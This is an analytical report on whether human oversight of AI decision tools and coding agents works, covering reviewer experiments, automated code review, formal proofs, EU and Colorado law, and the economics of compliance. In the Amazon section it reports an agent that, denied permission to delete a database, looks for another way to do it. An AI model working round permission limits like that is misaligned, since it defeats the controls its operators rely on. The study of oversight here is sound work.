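A rule that relies on reviewers may do harm if they often fail to check. Ben Green made this argument about government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes its main steps. Green argues that policies requiring human oversight assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though nobody has shown that they can. He says these policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

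The same could happen at the applicant-ranking firm. A customer asks whether the tool treats people with career breaks fairly. The salesperson replies that a recruiter reviews every ranking, the customer is satisfied, and the firm postpones an expensive test of the model. In this case the promise of oversight has made the product worse, because without that promise the customer might have insisted on the test.

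Whether a law invites this depends on which other requirements oversight can replace. Under the EU AI Act, oversight is one of several duties for high-risk systems and does not replace the others, so Green's objection is weaker here than against a law that relies on oversight alone. The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions does not apply when a human is really involved, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether the involvement is real, so the objection is stronger there.

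Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They call its careless use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The phrase comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can take over. Wilson and colleagues argue that most AI decision systems have no such loop. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase what the person can see, when they can intervene or whether their intervention changes anything. Wilson and colleagues advise readers who come across it to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is of that effect.

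This is convincing as a criticism of marketing. A stricter definition partly answers it, because anyone can check whether a system waits for a person's approval before it acts. But a system can meet that definition even if the person approves without reading anything.

Wilson and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Adding people reduced performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination brought gains when the people were better. If this holds for code review, human reviewers may reduce average accuracy more as agents improve. A legal duty of oversight has a somewhat different aim, since a reviewer who gets many small decisions wrong may still be worth having if she stops one disaster, though this would require evidence that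 she does.

The clinicians are an exception to the average. The AI alone was right in about 91% of readings and the clinicians alone in 87%, but together they reached 96%. The clinicians caught many of the AI's mistakes and avoided even more of their own with its help, so the study that measured automation bias is also evidence that human oversight can work.

### Designs that make people check

The best reply to Green is that most oversight has been badly designed and better designs can be tested. A few have been, with mixed results.

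Reviewers seem to approve fewer unsafe requests when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants decided whether to approve requests from an AI agent, including some that looked acceptable alone but completed something forbidden. With a conventional prompt, they approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%). With a prompt that gave more facts and organised them around the action's consequences, they approved 29 of 120 (24.2%). Most of the improvement came from the extra facts, since a plain chronological log of the same facts led to 39 unsafe approvals. The difference between the log and the consequence-based prompt could be due to chance.

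Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%. That drop matters little in an experiment where half the requests are unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe, the same rates would mean about 31 fewer unsafe approvals and about 580 more refusals of legitimate requests for every 10,000 requests. Users who face that many needless interruptions may switch the prompts off.

Explanations of an AI's output help reviewers less than one might expect. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports a randomised study in which clinicians in more than a dozen US states diagnosed hospital patients with the help of AI models, some of them systematically biased. Showing clinicians an explanation of the AI's output did not meaningfully offset the bias. Explanations also add to what a reviewer has to read, and someone in a hurry can be reassured just by seeing that there is one.

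Having people decide first has better support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 participants a nutrition task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. But participants rated the most helpful designs lowest, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A firm that chooses the review tool its engineers like most could therefore choose the least effective one.

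In code review, an engineer could read the original request and write down two inputs that might break the change, and only then look at the agent's description and the automated review. For the employment-gap fix, an obvious choice is a CV with an unexplained gap. This might take three minutes. It is a plausible extension of the nutrition experiment, which did not test it.

Another option is to withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Using the results from the 40 clinicians, the knee-scan researchers identified the range of AI outputs that misled people more often than it corrected them. They simulated hiding the diagnosis in that range and estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, assuming clinicians would then answer exactly as they had without the AI. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*,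 also argue that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. An automated code reviewer could show "not checked" instead of "no problems found" when its confidence is low, provided its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), rules set in advance failed as a remedy for fatigue. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. About 40% of those seven went ahead when people approved each action separately, compared with about 60% when people first wrote rules such as "never delete anything". Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which returned most decisions to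 the moment when they were least inclined to refuse. Developers might write stricter rules, but a firm would be wise to set the "never" rules itself.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but their study tested neither. Even a reviewer who properly rejects 3% of changes has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, so a long run justifies rereading some of those changes but not accusing the reviewer. Planting known faults gives clearer evidence of whether reviewers are checking. It also makes faults more common, and people in the tool-search experiment were less likely to miss a target when targets were more common.

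None of these designs gives a reviewer the authority to refuse a change. The applicant-ranking firm could make refusal easier by requiring a named manager to overrule the reviewer in writing before a blocked change can be released. The head of engineering could still release the fix on Friday, but she would have to put her name to the decision, and the reviewer could block the fix without first proving a fault.

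## Whether automated review can take over part of the duty

Even with better tools and more authority, a reviewer has to pay attention to every change. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued that people can't keep this up. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his view that someone who repeatedly has to approve an agent's actions will do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine blames the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. He compares this to an emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm, but staff become less disciplined after weeks of false ones and somebody eventually misses a real emergency.

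Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports him, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But his emergency room example is odd, because treatment there doesn't wait for a nurse's approval. The nurse watches and steps in when necessary, which puts her on the loop. If attention fades there too, a firm that replaces approvals with alerts will have the same problem. Asking people for fewer decisions would probably help in both arrangements.

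### What Amazon leaves to people

Brandwine still gives people a role, which he calls "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the activity log records that an agent acted on Eric's behalf, rather than that Eric did it. Whoever deployed an agent has to answer for an outage caused by a script that the agent wrote and ran, even if nobody approved the script.

Amazon relies on restricted permissions to prevent much of the damage. It combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a cap on each agent's rights, and narrower rights that it generates for each task. Brandwine describes an agent that has to upgrade a database and fixates on deleting and recreating it. Telling the agent that it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt live systems works much better. According to The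 Next Web, none of these measures is foolproof.

Accountability is also weaker than oversight. Knowing whom to blame for an outage doesn't help anyone notice it sooner, though it gives the person who deployed the agent a reason to set it up carefully. Amazon sells coding agents and benefits if customers stop approving every step. After the outages in March, it also reportedly required two people to review changes to its critical retail systems. The two positions are compatible if Amazon reserves human approval for the changes that could do the most harm.

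The full case for dropping per-change approval relies on several controls used together. Tests check the behaviour engineers thought of, and an automated reviewer looks for other faults. Permissions limit what a bad change can damage, and monitoring finds some of the faults that got through. For a correction to an invoice, a tired engineer who clicks "approve" adds very little to these controls.

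### GitHub's AI reviewer and the maintainers' workload

Automated review may not save people time while a person still makes the final decision. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied what happened after GitHub introduced Copilot's reviewer in February 2025. They collected about 975,000 pull requests from March 2024 to February 2026, across 3,937 open-source projects written mainly in Python.

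The study followed maintainers, the people who review and merge changes to a project. Of these, 689 started using the AI reviewer at different times and 1,902 never did. Like the studies of delivery targets, it used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing maintainers who had started using the AI reviewer with those who had not yet used it.

| Outcome for each maintainer | Approximate change |
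|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed | +10% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests from human accounts | +8% |
| Pull requests from bot accounts | +5% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | −34% |

The averages don't show that submissions from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the level of the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them, with a chance of merging at any given moment about 4% higher than without a Copilot review. For pull requests from bots, that chance was about 21% lower with a Copilot review. Copilot's speed advantage shrank as changes got larger.

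Most of these bots follow fixed rules, for instance to update outside components, and coding agents submitted only 1.7% of the pull requests. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because a maintainer who handles more pull requests in a month is more likely to come across the AI reviewer. Xu and colleagues left out each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request to reduce this problem, but some of it may remain. They also didn't count the bugs that anyone caught or missed.

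In this study a human maintainer still decided whether to merge, so the results describe an AI reviewer added to human approval. A firm that wants to save reviewers' time has to remove human approval for some changes, and then it matters what the automated reviewer misses.

### What automated reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer's precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall is the share of all faults that it finds. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because somebody can check each warning. Recall is harder to measure, because a firm has to know about faults that nobody reported.

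Published figures on precision look good. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its engineers marked less than 1% of its automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, though an engineer in a hurry may not mark a wrong one. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. In one case it flagged a single changed line that would have broken the login checks of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

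Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers a much larger search for security flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119 by May 2026, and the 1,900 may not be typical of the rest. These figures also don't measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed.

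Logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, are hard for automated tools to find because they rarely cause the crashes and other failures those tools detect. In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

The incomplete fix for employment gaps, which ignores gaps that applicants don't explain, is a bug of this kind. The rule it breaks is stated in the customer's complaint but not in the code. An automated reviewer that can read the complaint might well notice the problem, and an engineer who hasn't read the complaint probably won't, so access to it may matter more here than whether the reviewer is a person.

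OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people paid to review it, but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so human reviewers are unlikely to catch more bugs of this kind than models do now. A firm still can't infer from this result how well either would review a ranking model whose purpose only a few employees understand.

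### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

Imperfect checks can work well together if they miss different faults. Suppose an agent's changes contain 100 faults, the tests miss 30 of them, and an automated reviewer misses 30% of those. Nine faults get through. Now suppose the reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent on 15 of the 30, so it misses all 15 and about five of the others. About 20 faults then get through, more than twice as many.

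Shared errors were a problem in software engineering long before language models. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, apparently because the programmers had found the same parts of the task difficult.

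Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even across developers. Using a reviewer model from a different developer is therefore sensible, but it may help less as models improve. Neither experiment involved code review, so they don't show how many bugs an agent would miss in code written by its own model.

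The Claude Code team has a second agent review a change without seeing the first agent's working history. This prevents the reviewer from picking up the first agent's reasoning, but both agents would share any misunderstanding that comes from the model's training. A firm could also give the reviewer the original request without the first agent's description of the change, and have it write its own tests.

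A person can also lose independence from the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she has learned to assess risk the way it does. She can still override the system, but her judgement is no longer entirely separate from it. An engineer who knows a codebase mainly through an agent's summaries may be in a similar position, which would make her approval a weaker second opinion than it appears.

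### How AI developers review their own models' code

Anthropic's account is the most detailed of those considered here. Its code output per engineer grew by 200% in the year to March 2026, and reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely. Anthropic responded by running its automated reviewer on nearly every pull request, and the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The increase doesn't prove that fewer faults reached customers, but the 16% figure suggests that human review had often been superficial.

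Such a review took about 20 minutes and generally cost customers $15 to $25. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for an engineer, 20 minutes of a person's time costs about $31, so the saving per change is modest. The larger advantage is that the company can start hundreds of automated reviews at once, while changes that need a human reviewer wait in a queue.

In March the company still described approval as a decision for people, but by September the Claude Code team let some changes merge without human approval. No law or contract prevented this quick change of policy.

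*Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where the company's coding agent, Codex, reviewed the vast majority of pull requests, often before a person did. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) explains that OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. This trade-off is reasonable when a person reads the code afterwards, but missed faults matter more when nobody does. A firm that drops human approval should probably set the reviewer to catch more faults, even if that means more false alarms.

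Both companies sell the tools they describe. They would help other firms more by publishing how many serious faults came from changes that no person had approved, and how many came from similar changes that a person had approved.

### Proof as a substitute for reading

A machine-checked proof can rule out a particular kind of fault completely, whereas tests and reviews can only make a fault less likely. An engineer, or now an AI, writes a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

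Until recently, formal verification took far too much work for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to patch some of them before the proofs would work.

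The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on generated inputs to try to make them crash. This tests only the inputs it tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB at 239 of the points where these tests enter the libraries. They show that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. Smith (2026) gives the proofs' length in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion lines. Nobody will read proofs of either length, but this isn't necessary if the software that checks them is sound.

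People still have to judge what the proof is about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, identify two gaps that a checker can't close. The mathematical model may not match the real program, and the specification (the exact statement of what the program should do) may not match what people want. Both authors work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but their examples are convincing.

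Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original research paper on the method. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

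Another example shows how a proof can be valid but worthless. Someone gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). When the tool wrote the claim down, it added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the checker would accept a proof of the claim.

At the applicant-ranking firm, an agent could correctly prove that no applicant loses points for a gap they have explained, yet leave the customer's complaint unresolved. A reviewer could spot the error much more easily here than in 180 lines of code, because she would only have to compare one sentence with the complaint. A recruiter could do it too. But "ranks people fairly" is very hard to state exactly, and the firm can prove only the parts that somebody has defined. Automated reviewers are an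 imperfect help with this. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications written by other models.

### Whether Article 14 favours someone who can intervene

The legal argument for taking people out of the approval step builds on Baum and Laux's view that a token approver is not an overseer. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system consciously and to intervene when necessary, so that its risks are substantially reduced. They therefore argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person in the loop. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring the former, while Article 22 of the GDPR seems to call for the latter.

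Suppose a customer's ranking tool rejects 600 applicants a week. One recruiter spends 50 minutes approving every rejection, at five seconds each. A second recruiter approves none of them. She spends the same 50 minutes studying ten unusual cases and never sees the other 590, but she can reverse any result or stop the tool. On Baum and Laux's account, only the second recruiter is overseeing the tool.

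This is a persuasive criticism of token approval, but it doesn't show that Article 14 disfavours approval in general. Under the article's rule on biometric identification, confirmation by two people counts as an oversight measure. A recruiter who approves each result could presumably satisfy the article too, if she has the time and ability to disagree.

The second recruiter also needs a real opportunity to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct it. If the ranking tool sends rejection emails immediately, the recruiter can't intervene in time either. Holding the emails for two days would give her a chance to find a mistake before it reaches anyone. She would also need to stay alert. Baum and Laux acknowledge that watching a system without taking part in its decisions can be more demanding than approving them, so Brandwine's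 problem applies here too.

An arrangement that satisfies Article 14 could still conflict with the GDPR. When nobody decides on individual rejections, they are probably based solely on automated processing, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The employer would then need one of the exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and would usually still have to offer human intervention on request. The employer would be safer if a recruiter made a genuine decision on each rejection and someone else oversaw the tool.

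Article 14 concerns the use of the finished product, so it doesn't let an engineering team stop approving pull requests. Some standards call for human approvers, including the Home Office's standard and SLSA's highest level for source code. Under these standards, automated review can inform the approvers but can't replace them. The EU's rules for financial firms may leave more room for automated review, because they call for an independent function without expressly requiring a person.

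### What a sample can find

A firm not subject to mandatory human oversight could let an automated reviewer approve its low-risk changes and have engineers read a random sample afterwards. A sample can miss rare failures, and how much this matters depends on the sampling rate and the defect rate.

The applicant-ranking firm makes about 2,000 low-risk changes a year. Suppose one in 200 has a serious fault that the automated reviewer missed, which makes ten a year. Engineers read a random 10% of the changes for 20 minutes each, and recognise half of the serious faults they come across. The chance that they find at least one fault in a year is

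1 − (1 − s × d)ᵏ

where s is the sampling rate, d is the chance of recognising a fault, and k is the number of faulty changes. With s = 0.1, d = 0.5 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The engineers will more likely than not go the whole year without finding any.

| Share of changes read | Hours a year | Faults found, of 10 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 0.25 | 78% |
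| 10% | 67 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 25% | 167 | 1.25 | 26% |
| 50% | 333 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 100% | 667 | 5 | 0.1% |

A clean sample is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose the engineers read 200 changes and found no serious faults. Even if they recognised every fault they saw, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of all changes, or 30 a year, had a serious fault. Since they recognise only half of these faults, the limit is about 60 a year.

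Sampling works much better against common failures. Suppose an update makes the automated reviewer worse, so that one in ten of the changes it approves has a serious fault. After three months the engineers have read about 50 changes, and there is a 92% chance that they have found at least one fault. But by then about 50 faulty changes have gone live. Baum and Laux point out that this kind of delayed review can improve later decisions but can't alter those already made. The firm could hold each week's changes until someone has read the sample, but that would also delay the changes outside the sample.

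The firm can find more faults in the same 67 hours by choosing which changes to read. If it can identify 200 changes that contain six of the ten faults, for instance by selecting those that touch code the ranking tool also uses, reading them finds three faults on average instead of 0.5. It should still read a few random changes, in case it is wrong about which ones are risky.

The firm can also test the automated reviewer directly, by giving it changes with known faults. The reviewer could go through 300 of them overnight, for $4,500 to $7,500 at the prices Anthropic gave in March. An engineer might need weeks, and would soon guess that it was a test. The firm could repeat the test before accepting each new version of the reviewer. Faults that once reached the firm's customers would make the best test cases, since invented ones may be easier to find.

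## Proving that oversight took place, and what failure costs

A firm can find out privately how good its reviewers are by planting known faults. But a regulator, court or rejected applicant checking months later can examine only what the firm recorded, which is often just that somebody clicked "approve". From January 2027, that record may not be enough for an employer in Colorado.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

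Colorado's law on automated decisions covers a hiring tool only if the tool's output "materially influences" the decision. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Without a further rule, any employer could claim that its recruiters looked at the score and then decided for themselves, and that would be hard to disprove.

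Rule 6.2, which the state's Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026, shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, Colorado presumes that the output influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided:

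- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had enough expertise in the subject
- reached a decision that did not match the output.

Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. Colorado still presumes that the score mattered, but the manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

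The requirement of enough time was added late. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed two versions of the rule, and neither mentioned time. One would have accepted proof that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output. The other focused on independent review, authority and understanding, and the adopted list mostly follows it. Time may be the hardest requirement for employers, because a recruiter who handled 600 applications in an afternoon may have had the authority and expertise but cannot have had enough time.

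The presumption only helps decide whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated. According to Staney, an employer that uses a covered tool must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. If the candidate requests a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without using AI. Many employers will probably find it cheaper to accept these duties than to avoid them by collecting evidence about every decision.

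The human review needs its own records. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) calls for a record of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to the reviewer, the outcome and a written justification. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or a subordinate of that person. The draft also protects the reviewer from retaliation. The Attorney General revised the draft before adopting it, so employers need to check the final wording.

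Engineers may also be the subjects of such a review. In one example in the draft, a tool does not recommend a software developer for promotion. Two people review the recommendation, but her employer still has to tell her what part the tool played.

### What the EU requires firms to log

The AI Act relies on logs instead of a presumption. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and significant changes and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. These duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

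None of this necessarily produces evidence of oversight. The applicant-ranking firm could probably comply by logging the model version, the applications and the rankings, without recording whether a recruiter opened any application. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 expressly requires a log of the people who verified the result. A firm that wants evidence of its customers' oversight should also log when the recruiter opened an application, what she changed and why.

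Six months is also short compared with other retention periods. Deployers in Colorado must keep records of their decisions and of their compliance for three years, according to USFN's *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules*. EU providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market. The applicant-ranking firm could therefore still prove in 2035 that its product had an override button, long after its customers had deleted all records of the button being used.

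Detailed logs also monitor the recruiter, and an AI system that used them to evaluate her could itself be high-risk.

### Four measures and how to game them

A firm can choose among several measures of review, and each is open to a different kind of abuse.

| Measure | What it can establish | How it misleads | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval records | which account approved which version, and when | a careless approval looks the same as a careful one | let an agent or a colleague use the account |
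| Time spent | that a review was too short to be real | a long review may be an interrupted one | leave the page open over lunch |
| Override rate | that reviewers can disagree and sometimes do | it falls when reviewers stop checking, but also when the tool improves | reverse a few results that hardly matter |
| Share of planted errors caught | how well reviewers find faults like the planted ones | real faults may be harder to find | plant easy faults, or warn the reviewers |

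The first two measures are better at exposing bad oversight than at proving good oversight. An engineer who approved 180 changed lines after four seconds did not read them, but one who took 20 minutes may have read them or may have been doing something else.

The override rate is the most misleading, because it appears to measure independent judgement. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 rankings wrong. A recruiter who corrects 30 of those errors and wrongly changes ten good rankings has an override rate of 4%. A recruiter who changes 40 rankings at random has the same rate, but on average corrects two errors and spoils 38 good rankings.

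Colorado's rule may encourage this kind of gaming, since a decision that differs from the tool's output counts in the employer's favour. The August draft has a similar weakness, because it treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign of meaningful human review. Carefully confirming a correct decision should count just as much.

Of the four measures, only planted errors have known right answers. To keep the test fair, somebody outside the team should choose the errors and keep the list. The firm also has to keep planted errors from reaching customers, for instance by blocking the merge even if the reviewer approves it.

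### Twenty out of 25

The applicant-ranking firm plants 25 errors in pull requests over three months, and its reviewers catch 20. The catch rate is 80%, but a different set of 25 errors might have given another result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for such cases, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.8, n is 25, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives a range of 61% to 91%. If reviewers face 100 serious faults a year, they would miss between 9 and 39 of them, assuming real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

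That range is too wide for most of a manager's purposes. If the reviewers catch only 16 of 25 in the next quarter, the drop could easily be chance. With 250 planted errors and the same 80% rate, the range would narrow to about 75–84%, but at 20 minutes each the reviews would take 83 hours instead of a little over eight. The range is even wider for individuals. For an engineer who catches four of five, it runs from 38% to 96%, so a bonus based on that result would mostly reward luck.

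The firm must also count false alarms, since a reviewer who blocks everything catches all 25 errors. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of faulty changes, but one wrongly blocks 5% of good changes and the other 40%. In 1,000 ordinary changes, 20 of them faulty, each would stop 16 faulty changes, but the first would also stop 49 good ones and the second 392. Colleagues would soon start to overrule the second reviewer, even when she was right.

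Although a test with only 25 defects gives an imprecise result, reviewers who catch 20 of them are very unlikely to be approving everything unread. Approval records and attendance sheets cannot show this. But a poor result might help a claimant in court, so a lawyer may advise the firm not to run the test. Regulators could discourage this by treating honest testing as a reason to reduce a fine.

### Fines and the gain from skimping

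From December 2027, a provider that breaches Article 14 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate, and what measures the company had taken. The GDPR's maximum for breaching the rules on automated decisions is higher, at €20 million or 4% of turnover.

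Colorado enforces its law through its Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. As Yam News reports, until 2030 a company gets 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

Whether a fine changes behaviour depends on the chance of being caught. In the simplest model, a firm gains by skimping when

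S > p × F

where S is the yearly saving, p is the yearly chance that an authority detects the breach, and F is the fine.

A customer of the applicant-ranking firm might have a turnover of €20 million. The product's manual requires recruiters to check one rejection in ten, which takes five hours a week. At €40 an hour for 50 weeks, dropping the checks would save the customer €10,000 a year. If the chance of detection is 1% and the likely fine is €200,000, the expected fine is €2,000, so the customer gains €8,000 a year by breaking the law. Even with the maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €600,000, the expected fine would be only €6,000. An authority that always imposed the maximum would need to catch about one such firm in 60 each year to make dropping the checks unprofitable.

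Nobody knows how likely firms are to be caught breaching their oversight duties, because no authority has started to enforce them. Even a very large fine could have little effect if the budget for inspectors is small. Token approvals make detection even less likely, because a firm's records can look perfect when its recruiters approve every ranking without checking it.

Other costs may matter more than the fine. If the checks prevent a 3% yearly chance of a discrimination claim costing €300,000, dropping them costs another €9,000 a year on average. That and the expected fine of €2,000 add up to more than the saving, so the customer is better off keeping the checks. The model also leaves out the many managers who obey the law because it is the law.

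Under Colorado's correction period, a first offender that corrects a violation within 60 days of being caught pays no penalty, so F is close to zero and waiting to comply looks attractive. But the correction period doesn't cover deliberate violations, and a firm that had written down this calculation would struggle to argue that its violation was accidental.

### A model of promises that courts may not enforce

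Customers can also demand a financial penalty by contract. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer's September 2026 model of penalties and effective oversight, analyses such payments from provider to client, not regulators' fines.

A client can't see whether a provider still has people who could catch the AI's mistakes, but the provider can offer to pay a large sum if the work fails. A provider with capable overseers would seldom have to pay, while one without them would pay often. If the sum is large enough, only a provider with capable overseers can afford to make the promise, so clients can tell the two apart, which economists call separation.

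The promised sum must exceed the value of the work, because the client can't prove every failure. To be made whole on average, the client needs

L ≥ v ÷ (θ × (1 − ξκ))

where L is the promised payment, v is the value of the work, and θ is the basic chance of proving a failure. The term ξκ reduces that chance when the tool that checks the work relies on the same AI model as the tool that produced it: ξ measures how far they share a model, and κ is the share of AI errors they have in common. With θ at 0.8 and both ξ and κ at 0.5, the client can prove 60% of failures. On a contract worth €100,000, the provider must promise at least €167,000, or 1.67 times its value.

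Courts may refuse to enforce such a sum. Under English law since the Supreme Court's 2015 *Cavendish* judgment, a payment for breach is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Bauer asks what would happen if courts accepted effective human oversight as such an interest. In the model, courts recognise the interest only where the market separates, and the market separates only if people expect courts to enforce large payments. The result is a loop:

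D(m) = 1 + λ × F(m)

Here m is the multiple of actual loss that the market expects courts to enforce, F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple is enough for separation, λ is the most that courts would add to plain compensation, and D(m) is the resulting multiple. A fixed point is a value of m for which D(m) = m.

The paper's figures for England imply a λ of 3. With that value, if the market expects a multiple of 1.5 and that is enough in 10% of cases, the resulting multiple is 1.3, so expectations fall until only compensation is left. If the market expects 2 and that is enough in 50% of cases, the resulting multiple is 2.5, so expectations rise. The 10% and 50% are invented, but Bauer puts England's tipping point at 1.77, between the two expected multiples. Compensation alone is always a fixed point, because no provider can separate itself with a multiple of 1 when proof is imperfect.

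The model also has a ceiling set by what the provider can pay. If insurers stop covering AI errors and this ceiling falls below the tipping point for long enough, expectations collapse. In Bauer's simulation, expectations had not recovered 30 periods after cover returned, though a one-period exclusion had no lasting effect.

The most doubtful assumption is that courts either enforce the payment in full or award only compensation, and do not act strategically or look ahead. Bauer acknowledges knowing of no court that has recognised maintaining human capability as a legitimate interest. The figures are calibrated from legal sources and an earlier paper by Bauer, not estimated from contracts or judgments, so the second decimal place in 1.77 means very little. A proof checker verified part of the argument, but not its assumptions.

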